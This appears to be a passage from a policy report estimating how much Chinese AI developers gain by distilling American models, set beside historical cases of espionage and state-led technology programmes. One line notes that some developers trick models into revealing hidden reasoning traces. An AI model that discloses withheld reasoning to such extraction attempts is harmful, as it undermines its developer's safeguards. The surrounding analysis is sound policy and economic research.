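Epoch found two rough cases. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so this looks like a sixfold saving. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's pipeline, and Epoch treats six as an upper bound for that model. The figure also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which Lambert says took the team millions of chip-hours. The other case is OpenAI's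 "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on some benchmarks and often know fewer facts. OpenAI also has full access to the larger models, which a rival does not.

### What reasoning traces add

Early copies of commercial models were less successful than R1's students. Wani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, for the finding that fine-tuning changes a model's style without giving it new knowledge, especially outside the subjects in the fine-tuning data. Chatbots of that time mostly answered straight away, whereas R1's students learned from reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A trace includes false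 starts and corrections, so a student can learn a method from it as well as a result.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much a teacher's reasoning traces help a small model learn to carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks, while one trained only on the actions completed 33.6%. A student trained with each passage of reasoning cut off after 250 characters did worse still, at 26.8%, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought. *Compress-Distill* (2026) instead rewrote traces to 12 to 30% of their original length in tokens. Training took much less compute, but students of every size scored lower than with the full traces.

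Some American companies defend against distillation by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI has never shown its models' full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. In the website experiment, hiding the reasoning lowered the student's success rate by about a fifth. The loss is probably larger for hard mathematics problems, where nearly all the useful work is in the reasoning trace, than for tasks whose steps are visible anyway. This loss also explains why some Chinese developers trick models into revealing their reasoning. Lambert objects to calling all distillation an attack, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he agrees that stopping this practice matters for the American lead.

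### Training with and without a teacher

Mistral ran the most direct test. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model in three ways: on traces from its larger model, Magistral Medium; by reinforcement learning alone; and on the traces followed by reinforcement learning. *Magistral* reports these scores (LiveCodeBench tests programming).

| Test | Traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Gain from the teacher |
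|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | +4.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | +10.9 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | −0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | +9.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | +5.0 |

The last column shows the teacher's value, which is the score with both minus the score with reinforcement learning only. It is 5 to 11 points in mathematics and programming and roughly zero in science. AIME has 30 questions a year, so five points is one and a half questions. DeepSeek had reported that small models did worse with reinforcement learning alone than with a teacher, but Mistral found that they did nearly as well. The most likely explanation is that Mistral had a better method of reinforcement learning. If so, a teacher helps most when a developer's own methods are weak.

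The experiment favours distillation because Mistral had the complete traces of its own model and no rival trying to block it. But it may understate what a Chinese developer gains, because Claude or GPT would be a stronger teacher than Magistral Medium. Mistral didn't match the three versions for compute, so the table doesn't show how much compute distillation saves.

DeepSeek's own models allow a rougher comparison at a larger scale. R1-Zero, which began reinforcement learning without first being trained on reasoning traces, scored 71.0 on AIME and 50.0 on LiveCodeBench. R1, which was trained on some traces first, scored 79.8 and 65.9. DeepSeek could have written such traces itself or generated them with R1-Zero, so the gap measures the benefit of training on traces first, regardless of their source.

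The best evidence from 2026 comes from a model trained without an outside teacher model. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company pre-trained its model on 30 trillion tokens of human writing, tried to remove AI-generated text, and taught it to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, and Microsoft calls it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. *microsoft strikes out on its own* points out that, in Microsoft's own tests, the model is best at mathematics and behind other models elsewhere. Some AI-written reasoning probably remained in the training data, because so much of it is now on the internet.

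Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a rich company can build a strong reasoning model without distilling from another developer's model, but it doesn't show that this is as fast as distilling. Microsoft used 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pre-training and didn't train a second version with an outside teacher for comparison. It also has a commercial reason to advertise the purity of its data to business customers. Even so, Microsoft concedes in its report that distilled capability is "faster to acquire", without estimating how much faster.

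Microsoft used its own model as a teacher. It collected the model's successful attempts from reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a fresh copy on them. About a million of these traces were enough for the copy to match its teacher, and much larger sets added little. A student model might need more traces from a rival, because they may suit it less well than its own. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of copying levels off.

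### How much text Chinese developers collected

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and MiniMax. Interconnects converts these into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion
16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable for a larger effort. On these figures, the two companies collected enough to improve their post-training noticeably.

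The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, because Anthropic gave the number of exchanges but not their length. An exchange may be a one-line answer or a long piece of programming. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be 16 billion, less than Olmo 3's set. Coding agents usually resend the whole conversation at every step, so adding up the full lengths of their exchanges could count the same text dozens of times. Developers also discard many answers before training.

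The same assumption gives DeepSeek 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens for its 150,000 exchanges. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on V4, but it is nearly as much text as the models distilled from R1 needed, so the amount alone doesn't show whether the effect was negligible. The effect also depends on how many of the exchanges contained worked reasoning. DeepSeek also sought grades and politically acceptable answers, and Anthropic lists all three targets without giving their proportions.

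### Disagreement about the benefit

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches a factor of ten, which is roughly the compute disadvantage of the smaller Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a tenfold gap would shrink to an effective gap of about 3.3. Epoch still considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how such companies keep up, ahead of inventing their own methods and copying other people's, both of which also help American companies.

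Lambert puts the benefit lower. He wrote in February that distillation can help a developer catch up much faster in a skill it has no training pipeline for, but that it was not a crucial factor in Chinese post-training. In the July podcast with Florian Brand, who tracks open models with him, he estimated the gain at "a few months on a specific domain". The average gain across all skills is smaller if distillation helps with only some of them. For example, a developer that saves three months in two out of ten equally important skills saves an average of 0.6 months.

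Lambert also thinks the benefit of distillation is falling. Most of the gains from post-training once came from fine-tuning, but a growing share now comes from reinforcement learning. The hard part is often finding good problems and building environments in which a model can practise, and a teacher model's answers help little with that. Lambert argues for open models and against broad limits on distillation, so he is not neutral, but he has built the kind of training set in question.

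Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. One of the best open sets of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and researchers who tried to improve on it with newer and stronger teachers have mostly failed without knowing why. If Chinese developers have the same difficulty, losing access to Claude would do them little harm, because they could use an older open-weight model instead. Lambert suspects that they have found ways around the problem. Brand considers it an open question how much advantage the latest Claude has over an open model two generations older, and the value of unauthorised distillation depends largely on that advantage.

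Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, attributes their distillation to a shortage of data. American developers buy worked solutions from companies such as Mercor and Scale, which pay experts to write them, but Xu found no comparable industry in China. In his newsletter, Interconnected, he argues that independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they have little data of their own, while Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. He expects that cutting off distillation would hurt the independents most, but only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than a chip industry.

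Xu's division between large groups and independents fits the companies that Anthropic named in February better than those it named later. In June, Anthropic attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than it had attributed to the three independents combined. Xu allowed for this, claiming only that large groups need distillation less. But a company with good substitutes would have had less reason to collect so much. His forecast of a short setback has some support, since Lambert and Brand had heard by July of new Chinese companies selling training data.

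The American agencies' claim that distillation significantly reduces development time goes further than any of these estimates. Anthropic likewise says that competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time" needed to develop them independently. Both could be right about a single skill, but a developer that collects examples of computer use in a week instead of spending three months writing them might not release its next model any sooner if something else is delaying it.

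### From saved compute to saved months

Even a firm estimate of the compute saved would not give the number of months gained. Distillation makes only some of a developer's work cheaper, and Epoch notes that MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If a share f of all compute goes on work that distillation makes s times cheaper, the total saving is a factor of

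1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With f at a quarter and s at five, the factor is only 1.25. Under the assumptions used earlier for smuggled chips, that compute doubles every nine months and accounts for half of all progress, this equals about a month and a half of progress. If distillation instead cut the compute needed for all of the developer's work by a factor of three, the same calculation would give seven months, which is as long as the average Chinese lag. The evidence doesn't exclude either case.

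How much sooner distillation lets a developer release a model also depends on what other work is happening at the same time. Suppose pre-training takes three months, and meanwhile another team prepares the fine-tuning data. If writing the data would take four months and distilling it takes one, the developer saves three months of labour, but fine-tuning starts only one month sooner because it has to wait for pre-training to finish. A company may also spend what it saves on training a larger model, which would be better but would not come out sooner.

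Reinforcement learning results offer one way to estimate how much training time a gain in scores saves. Microsoft AI reports that its scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. If each doubling of the steps added five points on AIME, the five points that Mistral's student gained from its teacher on the 2024 questions would equal the gain from one doubling. A run that takes six weeks with the teacher would then take 12 without it. The figure of five points per doubling is invented, and each developer would have to measure its own curve.

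In a proper experiment, a developer would give equally able teams the same compute and identical copies of one large pre-trained model. One team could train its copy on answers from the best American model, one only on answers from an older open-weight model, and one only on data written by people or by its own model. The developer would record the day each copy reached each of a series of capability levels. It would then repeat the comparison with its next model, because a team that relies on another developer's model may save time in the first round but learn less that helps it in the next. A large Chinese developer could afford a smaller version of this experiment. Brand doubts that anyone will publish the results, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the American model's reasoning.

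## Measured returns to espionage and technology transfer in the past

Training experiments can measure how much a stronger model's answers improve one product, but not how years of copying affect an industry. A few older cases allow an estimate of that longer-term effect. East Germany is the best documented, because its spies' records survived and economists could compare them with each industry's output. Espionage made East German factories noticeably more productive at little cost, but they remained far behind West German ones.

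### The East German archive

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, stole some of what the country could not buy. Its informants were mostly engineers and scientists in mid-level jobs at Western companies. East German state companies told the Stasi what they needed. In November 1986 the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants supplied several of the items between May and September 1988.

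The Stasi's database of this material survived by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the spying was worth. The database lists 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords (Glitz and Meyersson 2017, a working paper of the same title). The two economists assigned about half of the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries. An item with the keywords "optoelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both electronics and chemicals. This linked 151,627 items to industries, and two-thirds of those items concerned computers and electronics.

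Glitz and Meyersson measured the technical level of each industry by its total factor productivity (TFP). They then tested whether the gap with West Germany narrowed faster where more information had arrived. In words, their equation is

change in gap = a × information + b × patent gap + c × current gap + industry effect + period effect

The gap is the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP, and its change is measured over three years. "Information" is the number of items from the preceding three years divided by the industry's output. Patents are a proxy for each country's own research. The industry effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, and the period effect accounts for events that affected all industries at once. In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson find that a one-standard-deviation increase in information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage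 points.

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. This comparison understates the benefit of spying if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, and overstates it if the Stasi favoured industries that were about to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the estimate using changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably did not plan. One version relies on informants already in place in 1970, and another on productive informants who stopped reporting, for instance because they retired or lost their jobs. In the working paper, the estimated benefit rose by about a third in the first version and more than doubled in the second. The economists also checked 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's reports, and found almost no relation between the reports and productivity growth there.

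The study's main weakness is that it covers only 16 industries. Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix includes a stricter statistical test designed for such small numbers. The basic estimate passes it, but the two versions based on informants do not (p = 0.15 for each). Over five-year periods, the basic estimate is about a third smaller and also fails the test. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

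### How much of the gap espionage closed

Glitz and Meyersson also simulated East German productivity without any espionage, and their estimate changed between versions of the paper. In the working paper, they estimated that the productivity gap with West Germany in 1989 would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A summary in Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives 9.5%. In the published article, they estimated that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower. This is equivalent to espionage raising the ratio by about 15%, the figure given in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

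The published figure should replace the working paper's older one of about six points, which is easy to misread. West German productivity exceeded East German productivity by 189% in 1989, and by the working paper's estimate the gap would have been 207% without espionage. The gap would therefore have been 18 percentage points wider, which is a 6.3% increase in the ratio of West to East German productivity. The effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in information is nearly the same in both versions (6.9 points in the working paper), so most of the revision probably comes from how the simulation carries that effect forward over two decades.

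The working paper's figures allow a comparison over time. The table gives West German productivity as a multiple of East German productivity.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.10 | 2.89 | 3.07 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.76 | 5.16 | 6.62 |

On these figures, espionage accounts for most of the small narrowing of the gap after 1972. If the larger published estimate of its effect is right, the gap would have widened without espionage. East German industry therefore depended on stolen technology more than the nearly constant gap suggests. Chinese AI development could be similarly dependent, even though its lag has been fairly steady.

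East Germany fell further behind the West in computers and electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, despite receiving about 100,000 items through espionage. The spying slowed the decline but could not reverse it, because the Western industry was advancing so quickly.

The gains also faded. According to the working paper, an industry whose productivity rose above its usual level lost about half of the gain over the next three years. Measurement errors would exaggerate this decline, because an industry whose productivity is overestimated at first will seem to fall back later. But if the pattern is at least partly real, East Germany had to keep stealing technology to maintain its gains.

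### A few valuable reports

Most of what the Stasi collected was of little use. It began grading its material in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the working paper, one such item narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as an average item. Items with a low grade also seem to have helped, while those graded "valuable" did not, so the Stasi's evaluators may have been poor judges of what a factory could use. Still, the gains were concentrated in a few items, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of harm that counts stolen files, or exchanges with a chatbot, as if they were equally useful.

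East German industries also benefited much more when they were close to the Western level. The same amount of information had 12 times the effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who nearly understood a technology could use a stolen document about it. Leading Chinese AI developers are months behind, so by this measure they should be able to use much of what they obtain.

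The spying was cheap relative to its returns, which the American Economic Association's summary puts at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch told a parliamentary committee that its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. He had no reason to exaggerate, so the figure may be too low, and it excludes what companies spent on using the material. But the spying would still have been very profitable if it had cost many times more.

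### Did espionage replace research?

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, one standard deviation more information reduced patent applications by about half the East German average, though the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07). Patents are also an imperfect measure of research here, because adapting a Western design can take as much work as inventing one without producing anything new enough to patent.

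The research that East German companies gave up because of espionage offset only about a quarter of the direct productivity gain from stolen technology. If the companies had patented the same amount with or without espionage, the simulated productivity loss from having no espionage would have been about a third larger than the working paper's main figure.

Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, provide some evidence that copying taught people skills. They followed more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Inventors in fields that had received more stolen knowledge were more likely to find new organisations and continue patenting in reunified Germany. The Stasi no longer supplied them with stolen knowledge, so at least some of them had probably gained lasting skills. They may also have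 done better because West German employers had more jobs in those fields, although Hünermund and Hipp tried to allow for this by using the same kind of variation in informants.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's technical espionage, judged it a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Her verdict is compatible with the economists' results, because espionage left East Germany better off than it would have been otherwise but did not make it a leader in advanced technology. Meyersson himself called espionage a way to keep up rather than to lead, according to an article relayed by OODA Loop.

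### Soviet computers and the atomic bomb

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a common family of computers for the Soviet bloc on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Soviet institutes had designed capable machines of their own, but many were incompatible with one another and had little software. A machine compatible with the System/360 could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written. This saved a great deal of work, since the operating system had been one of the hardest parts of IBM's project.

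To copy Western computers, East German engineers had taken apart more than a dozen of them by 1970, including IBM's System/360. By 1973, nine years after IBM announced the System/360, the Dresden company Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year.

Compatibility with IBM probably also helped keep the Soviet bloc behind. Its engineers had to wait for IBM to release a new generation before they could obtain it, study it and build their own version. Soviet teams with original designs lost money and staff to the common project. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends instead of sustained progress. But the lag might have been just as long with original designs, because they too would have needed reliable components, which Soviet factories had trouble making.

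The atomic bomb is a better case for measuring time saved, because the Soviet Union built both a copy and its own design. The bomb it tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter, more powerful bomb that its own physicists had designed. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the project one or two years. The interval between the tests fits this estimate but doesn't prove it, because the physicists prioritised the copy and might have finished their own design sooner if they had started with it.

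Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet bomb project a design, but the project still had to obtain uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium, which took much of the time before the first Soviet test in 1949. His information spared the physicists some experiments and mistaken approaches, but it was useful only because they were skilled enough to check it.

### Weapons that resist copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder because modern weapons are so complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite modern communications and cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money, contrary to the view of many international relations scholars that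 a rising country gains from being behind because it can adopt what the leaders have already worked out.

Their explanation is that a modern weapon has so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build it exists only as experience. In War on the Rocks, they quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". They also note in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China has had persistent trouble with jet engines.

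In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted that the argument holds for the most advanced weapons but objected that much of the technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the journal that had published the original article. Some specialists had earlier taken nearly the opposite view. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from January 2014, a witness attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign technology, bought and stolen.

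Imperial Germany and modern China can illustrate how complexity hinders imitation, but two cases can't measure the delay it causes, because the countries differ in many other ways, including how much heavy industry they started with relative to the leader. The claim that imitation saves no time is also stronger than the East German evidence supports, at least for civilian industry. But the two studies agree that a country gets little from technology far beyond what its own engineers can build.

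### Joint ventures in the car industry

Lawful technology transfer is easier to study than espionage because companies don't hide it. China long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese ones in return for access to its market. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these ventures improved the Chinese partners' own cars.

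Bai and colleagues compared different aspects of quality within the same car, because simply comparing carmakers with and without foreign partners would mislead if foreign companies had chosen the best partners, as they may have. Suppose one foreign company is known for good engines and another for comfortable interiors. If knowledge passes through the joint ventures, the first company's Chinese partner should improve its own cars most in their engines and the second's should improve most in interiors, a pattern that general competence would not produce.

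The Chinese carmakers came to share their foreign partners' strengths. Workers who changed employers and suppliers that served both companies appear to have carried much of the knowledge. The ownership tie accounted for only 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese carmakers' own models between 2001 and 2014. In an earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2023) estimated that, compared with foreign investment without the rule, the rule raised the quality of these models by 3.8% to 12.7% and their sales by 0.9% to 3.9%.

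The 8.3% comes from comparing Chinese carmakers that had foreign partners with those that didn't, so it leaves out whatever both groups learned from foreign carmakers. Carmakers without a foreign partner could still hire the same workers and buy from the same suppliers. The result suggests that forcing companies to share knowledge added little to what spread anyway.

Analysts could apply the same method to distillation. If Claude's answers made a large difference, Kimi should have improved more in the skills covered by Moonshot's requests to Claude than in other skills, especially where Claude was stronger than other American models. But a company may also use other methods to work hardest on the skills it tries to copy, so the test would still need a comparison with developers that had the same priorities but did not use Claude.

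### AI as a target for copying

Model weights are easier to copy than any technology in these older cases because the file is the finished product. Soviet physicists had a description of the bomb but still needed years to produce the plutonium. Jet engines also have to work almost perfectly, whereas a copied chatbot can still sell if it is slightly worse than the original.

Engineers can learn less from a trained model's weights than from a computer. They can take a computer apart and see how its parts fit together, but weights reveal little about the data and experiments that produced them. Whoever stole the weights would still need their own methods to build a successor.

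The Gillis' argument is weaker for AI because methods can be written down. If a valuable algorithmic secret can be a few sentences long, as Toner says, it can be stolen in a short document. The East German results suggest that one such secret could be worth more than thousands of ordinary files. Tacit knowledge still matters in AI, but it is probably less of an obstacle for Chinese AI developers than for China's aircraft industry, because the AI developers' engineers already train models close to the best.

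Distillation has hardly any parallel in the older cases. Carl Zeiss Jena waited about a year and a half for the first items on its list and could get only what its informants had access to. A developer using distillation can question a new American model on the day it becomes available and choose questions that address its own model's weaknesses. The nearest older equivalent is buying a rival's machine and taking it apart. Unlike the seller of a machine, an AI company can still intervene after the sale by closing the customer's account or changing its model's answers.

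Compute limits AI development as uranium limited the bomb project. A stolen method may make better use of chips but does not supply any, so a country short of chips can know how to train a better model and still be unable to train it.

Rapid progress in AI also makes copying less rewarding. If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and advances as fast as the frontier, its own models will match a stolen American one after seven months. After that, the theft gives no further advantage unless the developer has learned something from it that improves later models. Copied AI loses its value faster than East Germany's copied computers did, but a developer that can copy within weeks also has less lost time to make up.

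Chinese developers have many lawful alternatives to theft that East Germany lacked, which may make stolen technology worth less to them. The East German data offer little support for this, since espionage helped industries with relatively good access to imports about as much as those without it. But even the better-supplied industries imported far less than their West German counterparts, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of access to foreign technology. No East German company could download a nearly current Western product and build on it, as a Chinese developer can with an open-weight model.

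## State-led technology programmes in other industries and countries

East Germany's stolen technology went to industries that the state also owned and planned. Other governments have tried to speed up an industry openly, by paying companies and laboratories to develop the technology it lacked. Such programmes are often taken to show that governments are better at catching up than at choosing the next technology, and that support works better where many companies compete. Both lessons have exceptions, and people disagree about how far either applies to frontier AI.

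### Japan's chip project and the Fifth Generation

In 1974 news reached Tokyo that IBM was planning a computer, the Future System, with memory chips that held a million bits. Shoji Tanaka, the professor who campaigned for a national response, recalled that Japan was only starting to produce 1,000-bit chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*. Okuyama, who heads the chip company Floadia, estimates that Japan would have reached one megabit in 1988, eight years after IBM's target of 1980. The estimate starts from the 16-kilobit chip that Japanese engineers were about to begin work on, and allows three years for each of four generations: 16, 64 and 256 kilobits, and one megabit.

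The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) responded with the VLSI project of 1976 to 1980, named after very-large-scale integration, the packing of many circuits onto one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba set up a joint laboratory to improve manufacturing methods but kept competing for sales. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that MITI paid 30 billion yen and the companies together paid another 30 billion. The museum gives a total of about 70 billion yen, including 29 billion in subsidies. The companies were trying to match the Future System, which IBM had abandoned in 1975.

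By 1989 Japanese companies had 53% of the world chip market and American ones 37%. It is uncertain how much of this the project caused. Sigurdson also credits careful quality control and the profits that these large electrical groups could move into chips from other businesses. Some company insiders said the project helped only the makers of chipmaking equipment. An article from the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, described the Japanese state's spending on promoting technology as strikingly low. Japanese companies were selling one-megabit chips by 1986. A crude comparison based on Okuyama's reconstruction puts this two years earlier than the old pace would have allowed, but the project is only one possible reason.

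In 1982 MITI launched its next large computer project, the Fifth Generation project, with which it aimed to lead the field. The goal was to produce computers that reason from stored knowledge. The researchers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. They built special machines for this, including one with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes these machines as the largest and fastest of their kind. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at 54 billion yen ($417 million). The machines had hardly any customers. Ordinary computers improved quickly, and AI later advanced mainly by learning from data, not from rules that people had written.

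Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that the goal of the Fifth Generation project was basic research for the benefit of the international community, never commercial success. That is a fair defence against the charge of failed industrial policy, but it doesn't justify the choice of technology. The project did have other benefits. Watkins, in notes on a 1992 New York Times article, mentions hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers trained in advanced computer science, though Ishikawa counts only about 100 on the project itself. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks its main effect abroad was to prompt other governments to reorganise their computing research.

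MITI spent nearly twice as much on the Fifth Generation as on VLSI, though over 11 years instead of four, so a lack of money probably does not explain the different outcomes. In the VLSI project, the companies paid half the cost and had products that could use the results. The project's planners made a serious mistake in expecting that chipmakers would soon have to draw circuits with electron beams, because optical methods kept improving and remained good enough. The mistake probably did little harm, since much of what the companies learned applied to both methods. The Fifth Generation researchers had no such fallback because they built their machines around logic programming.

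### South Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, launched the heavy and chemical industry drive in January 1973, when he feared that American troops would leave. The state directed loans to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. Its planners took much of this from a 1958 Japanese plan. Foreign lenders were sceptical, and the World Bank had concluded in 1969 that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

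Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. In its simplest form the equation is

log(output) = industry effect + year effect + b × targeted

with a separate b for each year. "Targeted" is one for industries named in the drive's laws and zero for all others, so b measures how far the two groups have moved apart since 1972. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100% more than in the others, and their labour productivity rose by over 15% more. These gains outlasted the drive, and some of the export gains appeared only after 1979, so an evaluation at the end of the programme would have missed them.

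There is less reason here than in most studies of subsidies to worry that the government picked industries that would have grown anyway, because Park's motives were military and foreign bankers did not expect the chosen industries to thrive. But the planners were following Japan's example, which may have led them to industries that suited a country at Korea's stage of development. Lane therefore also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad. He found no sign that the loans deprived other industries of investment, and companies that bought from the targeted industries grew too. The study establishes that the policy changed what Korea could make, but it doesn't count what the drive cost, so it can't show whether the change was worth the money. Earlier research cited by Lane was more negative, including a 1990 study by Yoo which argued that the drive may have hurt Korea's exports.

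### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, when the American government already had some of the world's best computer scientists. AIWS, a website on AI policy and history, describes the initiative as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. According to *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA wanted an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, software to manage naval battles, and robotic vehicles for the army, and also paid for research on new chips and computer designs. Many companies and universities took part.

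Strategic Computing missed its overall goals but met some specific targets, according to AIWS. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* calls the idea "too futuristic for its time", which is probably right about the hardware. Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation were both right to back parallel computing, in which many processors work at once, as they do in today's AI chips. But both failed to build the whole technology they wanted, and much of their money went into software based on hand-written rules, which turned out to be the wrong approach for most of it.

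Nobody knows what American AI research would have achieved without the initiative. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether small steps forward justify billions in public money. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), asks what would have happened if DARPA had put the money into computer networks instead. DARPA had paid for much of the early research behind the internet. Bowen adds that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web with virtually no funding. But Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, so public money helped, though nobody had planned the result.

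### Chinese ships

China built less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said the country hoped to become the largest shipbuilder by 2015, and it did so years early. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates what China's shipbuilding policy cost and what would have happened without it.

The state did not publish its subsidies, so the three economists inferred them. They estimated what it cost shipyards to build ships, expand and enter the business, and treated the fall in Chinese costs after the policy began as subsidy. This method would also count any other unexplained improvement as state support. They then used these costs in a model where shipyards decide how much to build, how much to invest and whether to close, and newcomers decide whether to enter. They ran the model without the subsidies to estimate what would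 have happened in their absence.

China's shipbuilding subsidies came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). They raised investment by 140%, the entry of new firms by 120% and China's share of the world market by over 40%. About 70% of the expansion was business taken from Japanese and South Korean yards. The subsidies raised Chinese shipyards' lifetime profits by about 112 billion yuan, only 18% of what the state spent.

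More than two-thirds of the money went on helping new shipyards get started, for example with cheap land. Barwick and colleagues find this spending wasteful because it attracted small, inefficient firms. Subsidies for production and investment favoured larger and better yards, and each yuan spent on them brought in 1.53 yuan of extra revenue. The state might have had other reasons to build ships. The larger fleet lowered freight rates by about 6% and, on a rough calculation, increased China's trade by $144 billion a year, though extra trade is not the same as profit. The programme succeeded by Zhu's measure, but it was a poor investment.

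### Electric cars and an airliner

Chinese carmakers were far behind in petrol engines, and electric cars let them compete without catching up. The state funded research from 2001, subsidised buyers from 2009 to 2022, and for several years kept South Korean batteries out of subsidised cars. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates total support at about $231 billion up to 2023. China now makes most of the world's electric cars, and two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, make over half of the world's electric car batteries.

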